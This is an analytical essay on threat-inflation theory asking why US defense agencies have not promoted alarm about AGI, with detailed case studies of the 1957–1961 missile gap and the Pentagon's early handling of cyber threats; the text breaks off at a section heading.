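# Why Defense Agencies' Incentives to Exaggerate Threats Have Not Produced Alarm About AGI

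## Threat inflation and why AGI looks like an exception

Threat inflation is the exaggeration of danger for political effect. Political scientists apply the term mostly to U.S. defense policy. In a typical case, a president, general or senator describes an enemy as stronger or more hostile than the evidence warrants, and the public accepts a war or weapons program it might otherwise have refused. Many of these scholars put much of the blame on defense agencies (the military services, the Pentagon's civilian offices and the intelligence agencies), which depend on money from Congress and tend to get more when Congress is frightened.

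On this account, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, should suit defense agencies very well. Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies have warned that such systems could escape human control or help someone kill a great many people. The evidence is ambiguous, the worst case is extreme, and few outsiders can check the claims. Yet the warnings have not come from U.S. defense agencies. Informed people disagree about whether anyone has underrated the danger, but the puzzle remains either way. The theory of threat inflation concerns what an agency gains from a fear, and an agency can gain just as much even if the fear is unfounded.

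### What counts as inflation

Thrall and Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009), a collection of essays that grew out of the Iraq war, contains the definition of threat inflation that later writers quote: an effort by elites to create concern for a threat beyond "the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". The word "effort" suggests intent, but the contributors disagreed about whether officials had exaggerated deliberately, as Sarah Kreps noted in a 2011 review. Chaim Kaufmann argued that officials under George W. Bush knew what policy they wanted on Iraq and picked intelligence for its political usefulness. Robert Jervis thought they had mostly made an honest mistake. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had tried for decades to build nuclear ones and had obstructed inspectors, so almost everyone read the scattered evidence as a sign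 of active weapons programs.

Benjamin Friedman, in his Cato Institute chapter "Alarums and Excursions", defines threat inflation as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, whatever the speaker's intent. A speaker can inflate a threat without lying, for instance by describing a worst case and omitting its probability. This is relevant to AGI because much of the public argument concerns worst cases that have no agreed probability.

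Thrall and Cramer's volume compares four kinds of explanation for threat inflation. Realists, who study how states behave when no authority stands above them, argue that leaders tend to assume the worse interpretation because they cannot know what rivals intend and an underestimate may be fatal. Psychologists study how leaders think, and in the volume Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argue that ordinary cognitive biases favor hawkish views. Constructivists study the shared ideas and language that determine who counts as an enemy and which objections a politician can voice without seeming disloyal. Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz use this kind of approach to explain why Democrats acquiesced in the Iraq war. Domestic political explanations hold that people inside the country exaggerate threats because they gain votes, money or influence.

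The expectation about defense agencies comes from this last family of theories, and some evidence favors it. In *National security panics*, Cramer (2002) examined the private deliberations of American leaders during several public scares and did not find the patterns of reasoning that the psychological theories predict. Uncertainty did not seem necessary for a panic either, since she found no significant uncertainty in the panic of 1980. Jervis's reading of Iraq conflicts with hers, but the two may be right about different episodes.

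### How an agency turns danger into money

Friedman describes the mechanism in most detail. An agency wants a budget, a mission and autonomy. It survives by reliably producing what Congress created it to produce, and over time it settles into a doctrine, a fixed set of tasks that specialists carry out. The specialists in the most essential tasks rise to run the agency, and they promote people like themselves. Students of bureaucracy use the term "organizational essence" for the dominant view among an agency's members of its missions and capabilities. *Bureaucratic politics and foreign policy* (Halperin, Clapp and Kanter, 2006) devotes a chapter to such organizational interests. According to the summary by Brookings, its publisher, agencies and the individuals in them all have interests to preserve and promote, and a decision that looks like a deliberate move against another country may be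 a shaky compromise among rivals at home.

The agency also controls information. Few organizations can afford the satellites that count foreign missiles, and most of what they learn is secret. Reporters depend on official sources, and the prestige of uniformed officers makes their assessments hard to challenge. Voters have little reason to find out whether a threat is real. Each pays a small share of the cost through taxes or debt, so the effort is seldom worth it for any one person, while the agency and its contractors have a great deal at stake.

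Legislators could check the claims by holding hearings, commissioning outside studies and cutting budgets. But Friedman argues that members of Congress typically join the defense committees because of a base or factory at home, and they rarely attack the threat claims that justify a colleague's share. When they do challenge the executive's assessment, they usually argue that it understates the threat. The services have some reason to expose each other's exaggerations, since the Air Force could lose money if the Army inflated a threat. Friedman thinks a tradition dating from the Kennedy administration weakens this rivalry. Each service gets about the same share of the defense budget every year, so all of them do better by enlarging the total.

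The last step links a larger threat to a larger program. Niskanen (1968) expressed this step algebraically in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* while working at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that serves the Pentagon. He assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest total budget because salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with it. In his model, the bureau offers its whole output for one lump sum, which the funder can only accept or reject. Niskanen considered the Department of Defense a "pure" case, since it sells nothing by the unit.

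Suppose the value legislators place on each further unit of output Q falls as output grows, so that V = a − bQ. The most they would pay for the whole quantity is then B = aQ − (b/2)Q², and producing it costs at least cQ + dQ². The bureau head chooses the Q that maximizes B, provided B covers the cost. If demand is moderate, Q = 2(a − c)/(b + 2d), and the whole budget is needed to produce that output. If demand is strong, Q = a/b, where legislators place no value on the last unit and the budget exceeds the minimum cost. With Niskanen's numbers (a = 200, b = 1, c = 75, d = 0.25), a competitive industry would produce 100 units for 10,000, while the bureau produces 167 for 19,444.

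Alarm raises a, the value that legislators put on the first unit of protection. Increasing a from 200 to 250 in the same formulas gives an output of 233 and a budget of 31,111, so a 25 percent rise in that value increases the budget by 60 percent. Niskanen therefore expected bureaucrats to spend much of their time on promotion and to cite military "requirements", since a buyer who believes in a requirement does not haggle over quantity.

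Niskanen's algebra made a strong claim famous, and he concluded in a 1971 book that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast. Critics soon challenged the model. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, showed that the result holds only if the bureau can extract the full value of every unit from its sponsor. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that the model has the legislature reveal the most it would pay and then lets the bureaucrat choose, although in real budgeting the legislature chooses last. Niskanen defended the model by arguing that committees with unusually high demand for a bureau's services make the choice. Miller and Moe replied that, in that case, the legislature deserves most of the blame for oversized bureaus.

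This amendment matters more for AGI than the original model does. If raising the alarm helps an agency only when a committee already wants to buy the remedy, the agency gains little by warning of a danger whose remedy isn't produced in any member's district.

### Limits of the theory

Friedman expects defense agencies to exaggerate only some threats. The incentive is strongest in a large organization with one clear purpose, such as the Air Force, and weaker in a small or divided one. He suggests that the Coast Guard might hesitate to promote the terrorist threat if counterterrorism pulled it away from patrolling harbors. A new mission also requires a new division of labor and new leaders, and the current leaders are unlikely to give up their positions. He therefore concludes, "Agencies will not hype threats that seem to require doctrinal innovation." Budgets can also discourage exaggeration.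 The surface fleet competes for money mainly with the rest of the Navy, so the people running existing programs may see a new danger as further competition for funds.

Officers do not benefit from every kind of fear. Service members are killed and injured when a war comes, although professional norms discourage them from arguing against one in public. A general can press hard for a new aircraft and still be wary of the campaign in which it would fly. Some officials resist the incentive to exaggerate threats altogether. Kreps noted in her review that Robert Gates, as secretary of defense, supported lower defense spending "against all theories of bureaucratic politics".

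Politicians exaggerate threats as much as agencies do. Cramer traces four American panics to deliberate exaggeration by political players: the alarm of 1950 over a Soviet "Red Juggernaut", the missile gap of 1960, the "window of vulnerability" of 1980 and the Iraqi weapons scare of 2003. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, finds a long bipartisan tradition of persuading by fear. Her examples are China and climate change, and the arms industry has little interest in promoting the second. Presidents also play threats down when it suits them, for instance to cut military budgets or move funds from an old danger to a new one, so an agency's silence may reflect a president's wishes.

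The hardest problem is the lack of a benchmark, because nobody can call a threat inflated without some idea of its true size. Friedman concedes that prudent warning and inflation are difficult to separate when the speaker's job is to warn. After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors could look for the weapons, but no comparable inspection can settle how likely a future AI system is to escape control. Kreps raised the related worry that a literature that draws its lessons from the Iraq war may overpredict exaggeration. A scholar who studies only famous scares will also miss dangers that no agency promoted.

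### Dangers that an organization has no way to see

An agency may also stay quiet because its routines never reveal the danger. The best-known study of this, Eden's *Whole World on Fire*, examines why for more than half a century American war planners calculated the damage from a nuclear explosion by its blast and left out the fires, even though incendiary raids had burned down Hamburg and Tokyo and fire had ravaged Hiroshima.

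Eden's answer begins with the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. Officers thought of bombing as the destruction of particular targets, so they recruited people who could tell them what force would knock down a given structure. These analysts became very good at predicting blast. Fire seemed to depend on weather and too many other variables, so soon after the Second World War they judged it unpredictable, and that judgment became part of standard procedure. Eden calls the result an organizational frame. Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, summarizes her definition of a frame as the context that determines what an organization counts as a problem, how it represents the problem and which solutions it will consider. The planners had a "blast frame". The physicists Harold Brode and Theodore Postol argued that fire from larger weapons near cities would usually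 reach farther than blast and could be predicted about as well, but their findings did not enter the war plan. In 1992 the Pentagon decided not to reconsider the matter.

Eden (2004), in *City on Fire*, pointed out that planners who left out fire and counted only blast could demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. She rejects the motive a reader of Niskanen would suspect, that planners left fire out to justify a larger arsenal. In *Book Review on Fire*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Eden (2005) protested that she had argued "vigorously" against the notion that organizational interests explain the omission. On her evidence, the planners benefited from their frame but had not adopted it for that reason.

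Her critics offered other explanations. Hughes suspected that planners found mass fire too horrible to contemplate, or feared that the public would. Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, wrote that she had looked for evidence of both and found none, though she allowed that research on senior officers might turn some up. The physicist Peter Zimmerman objected that nobody had reliable methods for computing mass fires until the 1980s. In *Whole World on Fire*, his review of the book, Zimmerman (2005) saw only secrecy, pressure and government inertia at work. His point about the physics is strong for the early decades but much weaker for 1992. Eden conceded that she had treated as settled a scientific question that was still far from settled politically, so her study has a benchmark problem too.

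She also retells a story about a briefing on the nuclear war plan, where officers presented the results as percentages of targets destroyed. When someone in the audience asked how many people the plan would kill, the briefer replied, "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations," and carried on.

Budget-seeking and framing can both keep an agency silent about a danger, but different changes would end the silence. A budget-seeking official has noticed the danger and sees no profit in raising it, so new money should get him to speak. If a frame is the cause, no one at the agency has ever calculated the danger, and money alone will change little until someone rewrites the routines. CISAC's *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors* makes this point about fire from nuclear weapons: physicists' understanding is not enough until it enters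 the algorithms that planners use. Bakich's short review, *Whole World on Fire*, observes that frames are hardest to dislodge when failing to change has no large or immediate consequences. No nuclear war has corrected the planners, and a danger that lies in the future provides no correction either.

### Four dangers under one name

"AGI risk" covers several dangers that an agency would treat quite differently. The term AGI is itself loose. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, leaves the definition to each contributor. Most contributors settled on a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or beyond human level, with some autonomy.

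One danger, and the main one according to the race argument, is that a rival state gets AGI first. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts the most extreme version, in which AGI enables a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. He thinks such a strike will remain unreliable because the defender can use decoys, randomize its movements and switch delivery systems, and the attacker can never test the whole operation. Karl Mueller adds that leaders may act on a belief in such a strike even if it is infeasible, and might attack a rival's AI program to prevent it. Whether or not such a strike is possible, this kind of danger is familiar to a defense agency because it involves a named enemy, a lead to measure and equipment to buy.

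A second danger is misuse. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups who might use AGI to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to subvert a society from within. Defense agencies already have people who work on such weapons and on cyberattacks, so parts of this danger fall within their jobs.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot readily stop. It may involve no enemy, and the system could come from an American company or the agency's own supplier. Miles Brundage argues that unbridled competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, so going faster, the usual response to a rival, makes accidents more likely. Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view. She thinks the greater danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states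 misjudge each other, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. An official who shares her view, or who accepts the race argument, has a reason to give loss of control less weight.

Finally, a military's own AI may fail. A targeting aid may mistake a civilian truck for a missile launcher, or a planning tool may give a commander false information. Such failures fit agencies' existing routines for testing equipment and investigating accidents, but an agency that raised a public alarm about them would be criticizing its own program.

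The theory of threat inflation would predict the race argument, so that argument needs no special explanation. The puzzle is mainly why defense agencies have not raised alarm about loss of control and, to a lesser degree, misuse.

### Explanations and tests

Writers have proposed four explanations for defense agencies' silence about AGI, each giving a reason the danger might not lead to a larger budget. First, perhaps no agency owns the problem, so no official's career or budget would grow with it. Second, perhaps nothing can be bought to meet the threat, so a larger threat would not lead to a larger program. Third, civilians build the technology, which may deprive the agencies of their usual advantage in information. The Pentagon knows more about foreign missiles than anyone outside it, but an AI company knows its own models best. Fourth, the danger may fit no existing mission, so promoting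 it would require the doctrinal innovation that Friedman expects agencies to avoid, or an organizational frame may keep agencies from noticing it at all.

The simpler of two rival explanations is that officials considered the warnings and reasonably found them unconvincing. Independent intelligence agencies have some incentive to be accurate, since their job is to provide accurate information, and Fearon's argument shows that a careful scholar can doubt at least some of the more dramatic claims. But doubt cannot be the whole explanation. According to the theory of threat inflation, agencies have promoted many doubtful threats, so one would still have to explain why doubt held them back this time.

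The other rival explanation is political direction. Presidents can press agencies to follow their line on a threat, or at least not to contradict it in public, though Friedman thinks they seldom use this power against exaggeration. According to Tallo's University of Chicago dissertation on foreign policymaking, leaders who value control more than competence tend to exclude or politicize the bureaucracy. Officials also censor themselves. In Time's *The Rules of the Game*, Leslie Gelb, who had served in the Pentagon under Robert McNamara and worked on the Pentagon Papers, described the code as "You don't resign, you don't carry your case to the public". An agency may therefore be worried about a threat without saying so publicly.

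These accounts overlap, and a single silent agency could illustrate all of them. Comparison helps, because some dangers acquired an owner, a budget and loud official advocates while others did not. Five questions apply to every case:

1. Who would own the threat? An owner is an organization with the formal mission, staff and budget to deal with it.
2. What could an agency buy to meet it? The clearest evidence is a procurement line, a named item in the budget under which equipment or services are bought.
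3. Who builds the technology, and so who knows most about it?
4. Does the threat fit a mission that some organization already has?
5. Did officials believe in it?

Officials' beliefs are the hardest to establish, because the incentives distort their public statements. Better evidence comes from classified estimates that later became public, testimony under questioning, and money that officials moved out of other programs. If officials privately rated a danger high and said little, reasonable doubt does not explain their silence. If they rated it low and promoted it anyway, that is threat inflation in the strict sense. If they never assessed it, Eden's explanation is the more likely one.

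## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The missile gap was a lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that many American officials and senators expected the Soviet Union to have around 1960, but the lead never existed. The missile gap fits the theory of threat inflation better than any other famous American scare. It is also unusually well documented. The CIA and the State Department have since published most of the secret forecasts, including the dissents that each military service attached, so readers can compare each agency's predictions with what the Soviet Union built.

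### Sputnik and the Gaither report

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test, and in October and November Soviet rockets put the first two artificial satellites, Sputnik I and II, into orbit. American intelligence agencies had expected the Soviet Union to have its first usable ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. According to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, the agencies moved that date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

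The best-known warning came from a committee that had started work before the launches. In April 1957 the National Security Council, the president's forum for defense policy, had ordered several studies of civil defense and fallout shelters. H. Rowan Gaither chaired one of them, which involved more than ninety people, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on it. Its report, the Security Resources Panel's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), reached the Council on November 7, four days after the launch of Sputnik II. The report went well beyond shelters. In a passage reproduced in Ruhr University Bochum's *Gaither Report, 1957* (1957), the panel warned that by 1959 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, might be "almost completely vulnerable" to a Soviet ICBM attack.

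The Gaither panel tied the danger to a remedy from the start. According to a record in the nuclear archive of the advocacy group ICAAD, President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, explained that the panel's first concern was the safety of the Strategic Air Command, which it proposed a five-part program to protect. Killian also asked whether the panel's conclusion was valid, given the threat estimate behind it. That estimate was fairly conventional. The CIA's *Review of the Gaither Report* found that all but a few of the panel's significant claims about Soviet capabilities also appeared in what Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told a Senate subcommittee later that month.

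### What each service predicted

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgment by the CIA and the intelligence branches of the other departments. An agency that disagrees can state its view in a footnote. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the first estimate after Sputnik, said that the Soviet program had an extremely high priority and might be a "crash" effort. It projected ten prototype missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

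In August 1958 the analysts moved the date for the first ten Soviet missiles to 1959 and the date for 500 to 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. A footnote in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* explains that they chose the figures of 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to give some measure of what Soviet industry could do, and not as a forecast of what Soviet leaders wanted or would stockpile.

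By the summer of 1959 the Soviets had completed 25 ICBM tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of outside experts had expected, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). The panel concluded that the program's pace was "deliberate", and the intelligence agencies dropped the idea that it was a crash effort. In February 1960 the agencies forecast for the first time how many missiles the Soviet Union would have on launchers, and from then on the military services openly disagreed.

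The table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later concluded the Soviets had deployed. The forecasts come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The later counts are from Parkinson and Potter.

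| Date of estimate | Launchers in | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | no separate figure | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 4 |
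| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 100–200 | around 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | mid-1961 | 10–25 | no published dissent | about 50 | 4 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | no published dissent | about 250 | 91 |

In 1960, every agency overestimated how many launchers the Soviet Union would have. For mid-1963, the Air Force's August 1960 figure was nearly eight times the later count, the CIA's was more than four times, and the Army and Navy's was about twice. In the first of these estimates, the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the majority's range, and every agency thought the Soviets were unlikely to have more than 200 launchers by then. The Air Force disagreed with the majority about the later years, which no one could yet check.

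The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, based his forecast on Soviet aims. He thought the Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for deterring an American attack. He therefore expected them to build enough missiles to severely damage SAC's bases and, with somewhat less assurance, American missile sites, so his forecast of the Soviet force depended largely on the number and type of American targets. The majority had tried similar calculations, but by August 1960 they had concluded that the results varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable guide.

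Army intelligence gave more weight than the Air Force did to the failure to find Soviet missile sites. Early in 1960 an interagency committee examined about 95 places where the Soviets might be deploying ICBMs and confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. The Air Force had its own long list of suspected sites, but it shared its evidence with the committee only after the chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, demanded it in writing. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a Soviet program on the scale of the forecasts would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of such a workforce. Air Force officers replied that American spying was missing the evidence. The Army's intelligence chief wrote in a footnote that dismissing negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

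### What the services stood to gain

In 1960 the Air Force flew B-52 bombers, was bringing its first ICBM, Atlas, into service and was developing the Minuteman missile and the B-70 bomber. The prospect of a large Soviet missile force strengthened its case for buying more missiles and paying to keep bombers on alert. The service was also planning its forces for the years in which it expected the Soviet force to grow fastest. The State Department's document list *September 1961* includes a memorandum, dated three days before the estimate that closed the gap, in which General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, recommended long-range nuclear forces for 1963 to 1967.

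The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same defense budget, and a small Soviet missile force weakened the Air Force's case for funding. In June 1961 the Army's intelligence chief wrote that missile attacks on SAC bases "would not at present be a major threat" to America's ability to deliver nuclear weapons. Parkinson and Potter count thirty-six dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and conclude that the dissents "supported the short-term interests of the individual services".

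The services' figures fit their interests well, though not perfectly. One might expect the Army to welcome a larger Soviet threat, since its Nike-Zeus was the country's main project for shooting down ICBMs. DDRE's *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), from the Pentagon's research directorate, puts the cost of such defenses at about $2.4 billion through fiscal 1961. The Navy was building Polaris missile submarines, which looked more attractive if bombers on the ground were easy targets. Yet both services argued for low numbers. Perhaps they cared more about holding back the Air Force than about promoting their own weapons, or they judged the evidence better. In the footnotes, the services argue about Soviet launchers and never mention budgets, so their motive can only be inferred from the pattern.

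Rivalry among the services limited exaggeration somewhat, despite the fixed budget shares that Friedman thinks weaken it. The services repeatedly contradicted each other, and the lower figures were closer to the truth, but they did so in top-secret papers. Officials with clearances could read that the Army and Navy expected 200 Soviet launchers in mid-1963 and the Air Force expected 700, while newspaper readers mostly heard from Air Force generals and their allies in Congress. Even the Army and Navy's figure for mid-1961 in the August 1960 estimate, 50 launchers, was more than ten times too high.

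### Senators and a presidential candidate

General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy America's retaliatory forces. According to Parkinson and Potter, generals like him often challenged Eisenhower's defense policy and won support from influential senators, including Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy. Symington, Johnson and Kennedy all sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960.

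In January 1960 Senator Lyndon Johnson chaired a closed hearing on the new, lower estimates of Soviet missiles. Neil McElroy, the previous secretary of defense, had testified in 1959 that the Soviet Union could soon have a three-to-one lead. His successor, Thomas Gates, had just told the House that there was no gap, explaining that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Johnson asked CIA director Allen Dulles why the method had changed. Dulles answered that the agencies had more evidence than before, and the committee's lawyer cross-examined him until late afternoon. Dulles left angry and ordered a larger intelligence effort on Soviet missiles.

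Kennedy then made the missile gap a theme of his campaign. The secret estimates gave the critics considerable support, though Cramer blames politicians for this panic. In 1968 the CIA official Howard Stoertz reviewed the episode in what became the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He judged that the estimates had contributed to the crisis without causing it, that both defenders and critics of the administration used them in public, and that the forecast for mid-1961 had hardly changed by the election. A candidate who warned of a large Soviet missile force in 1960 was saying roughly what the CIA believed.

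Eisenhower's last defense secretary denied that there was a missile gap. Air Force generals had supporters in the Senate, and they kept warning of Soviet missile strength against the president's wishes.

### The correction

On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the overflights ended. In August a satellite in the secret Corona program returned the first usable pictures of the Soviet Union from space, and a December mission photographed an ICBM site. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's great ICBM force was practically nonexistent. By July better satellite pictures had revealed two ICBM complexes.

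The pictures and Penkovsky's reports suggested that every agency had been wrong to assume, from the SS-6's successful tests, that the Soviets would deploy this first ICBM widely. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds and burned a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

In their estimate of September 21, 1961, the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Later analysis put the number that summer at 4. The agencies' forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 proved right. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50 launchers at the time and about 250 in mid-1963. The public learned of the revision four days later from the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had himself promoted the idea of a missile gap.

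### How much secrecy explains

Defenders of the estimates blame the lack of evidence. David (2020) argues in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* that American intelligence had missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the time, including Sputnik. The Soviets also tried hard to mislead. In February 1959 Premier Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, and that summer CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. Sherman Kent, who supervised the estimates, wrote in a draft briefing of February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was so poor that he would rather have given no numbers. He felt obliged to give them because the missile was the one threat to which the United States had no answer. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous".

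These are mostly the CIA's verdicts on its own record, but the State Department's dissents independently support them. The State Department bought no missiles or bombers, yet in June 1961 its intelligence chief estimated that the Soviets had 75 to 125 launchers, more than the CIA did. He thought policymakers also needed to know the largest force the Soviets could have, which he put at 200. Caution could therefore lead an official to a high figure even when his department had no weapons to fund.

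Secrecy explains why every agency overestimated, but not why the Air Force did so most in every estimate, or why it dissented in favor of a higher number after the satellite pictures had persuaded the others. Self-interest may be the reason, or officers who believed missiles would decide a war may have expected the Soviets to think the same way. The Air Force made the same case in secret as its generals made in public, so it probably believed most of what it said and is a poor example of deliberate deception. The part of its forecast most open to the charge of inflation is the amount by which it exceeded the CIA's.

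### Why the alarm was easy to sell

SAC's mission was already to deter or fight a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and its own bases were the likely targets. The Air Force could meet the danger by buying more of what it already bought, without changing its mission or leaders. The Soviet state built the missiles in secret, so American agencies knew more about them than any outsider could. The Air Force's list of sites also included some that other government analysts had not yet examined.

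It also mattered that the two arsenals could be counted in the same units. The intelligence agencies' estimates did not compare Soviet ICBMs with American ones, but politicians could make the comparison themselves, and McElroy's three-to-one ratio was easy to understand. The same thing had happened with bombers. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes a 1955 air display at which apparently the same ten Soviet bombers flew past more than once. Observers thought they had seen at least 20 and estimated that the Soviets might have 40, which helped start an earlier scare over a "bomber gap".

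The missile gap was also easy to disprove because analysts could count Soviet launchers once satellites could photograph the launch sites. In June 1961 the majority estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. A little over three months later, it was 10 to 25.

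## How cyber threats gained a military command

Unlike Soviet missiles, computer networks seem to give defense agencies no special advantage in information. Private companies and universities built most of the networks, and businesses own the banks, pipelines and power plants that depend on them. Even so, the Pentagon acquired a cyber command and a cyber budget in the billions, and a defense secretary warned the public of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Defense agencies therefore do not always keep quiet about dangers that come from civilian technology.

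The test is imperfect because the military was involved early. The Pentagon had paid for the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET. According to *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, a history by Warner, the command's own historian, intelligence agencies and the armed services had been developing cyber capabilities since the 1970s. Still, defense officials took a long time to turn other people's networks into a military problem.

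### Warnings without an owner

In 1983 the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, alarmed President Reagan. He asked the Pentagon whether such a thing could happen. According to U.S. Cyber Command's official history, the answer was that something eerily similar had happened in 1979.

Few people outside government had reason to care about cyber threats until the 1990s, when businesses, foreign governments and the Pentagon all connected to the same internet. The Pentagon issued a secret directive on "information warfare" in 1992. In 1995 RAND ran a tabletop game about a conflict with Iran and concluded that the American homeland might no longer be safe from outside attack. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, warned in 1996 of a "tunnel of vulnerability".

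Officials had noticed the danger, but nobody had the job of dealing with it. Warner explains that no single official or agency could see the whole problem or had the authority to make users across the country take basic precautions. In 1996 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the military services, placed computer attack and defense under the existing category of "information operations", alongside psychological and electronic warfare. They remained in that category until somebody broke into the Pentagon's computers.

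### Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise

The first people to do so on a large scale worked for the U.S. government. In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs held a classified exercise called Eligible Receiver without warning the defenders. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba.

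The team used equipment and software that anyone could obtain. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle 2018) recounts how the team showed that it could compromise civilian infrastructure, then penetrated Pentagon networks deeply enough to seriously degrade military command and control. One of its leaders said the defenders were on the run by the third day and his team had used only about 30 percent of what it had. Other players hijacked a ship and took hostages, which brought in officers who normally handled terrorism and special operations. A Marine general who observed the exercise reported that the defenders struggled to tell a crime from an attack by a foreign state, so they could not decide whether the police or the military should respond.

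Major General John Campbell of the Air Force, who later led the response, told a reporter that nobody had been in charge of defending Pentagon networks, according to Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999). The NSA staged the attack and later gained a great deal from the response. But its team broke into working networks, and the Pentagon kept the results secret, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to frighten voters. More than twenty years later, the team's leaders were still pressing the government to release the records.

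In February 1998, intruders entered at least 11 defense systems over three weeks, while the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf during a confrontation with Iraq. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. Officials suspected an Iraqi attack because some of the traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of Iraq's few internet gateways. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, called it "the most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had seen. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the culprits were two teenagers in California and an older teenager in Israel who guided them.

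Satellite pictures had ended fears of a missile gap, but the discovery that teenagers were behind Solar Sunrise did not end the alarm about cyber threats. A 1999 briefing for the Joint Chiefs stated that Solar Sunrise had confirmed Eligible Receiver's findings that the Pentagon had no effective warning system, could not easily identify an attacker and was too badly organized to react. If teenagers could get in, a hostile government could presumably do more. This reasoning was sensible, but it meant that learning an attacker was weak gave nobody a reason to relax. Administrators soon detected another series of intrusions, which American officials named Moonlight Maze, and in 1999 an FBI official told Congress that intruders had taken large amounts of sensitive information from government networks.

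### A task force and a new vocabulary

In December 1998, eighteen months after the exercise, the Pentagon set up Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense, with Campbell in charge. It shared a site with the agency that ran the Pentagon's communications.

The military services argued over the task force at once. According to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019), the draft charter gave the top two jobs to Air Force officers, and the Navy asked for language that would split them between services. The Navy also resisted a rule that would automatically give the task force authority over Navy systems during an alert.

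Officers also described the problem in terms they already used. They created alert levels for networks, called INFOCON, modeled on the DEFCON levels for nuclear and conventional forces. A 2000 briefing by the task force sorted hackers into "generations", apparently copying the way air forces classify fighter aircraft. In 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, approved a plan under which the Pentagon would "fight the net" as it would a weapons system. The next year the Joint Chiefs listed cyberspace as a domain of military operations alongside land, sea, air and space, so it made sense to ask which general should command it.

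### The Air Force tries to claim cyberspace

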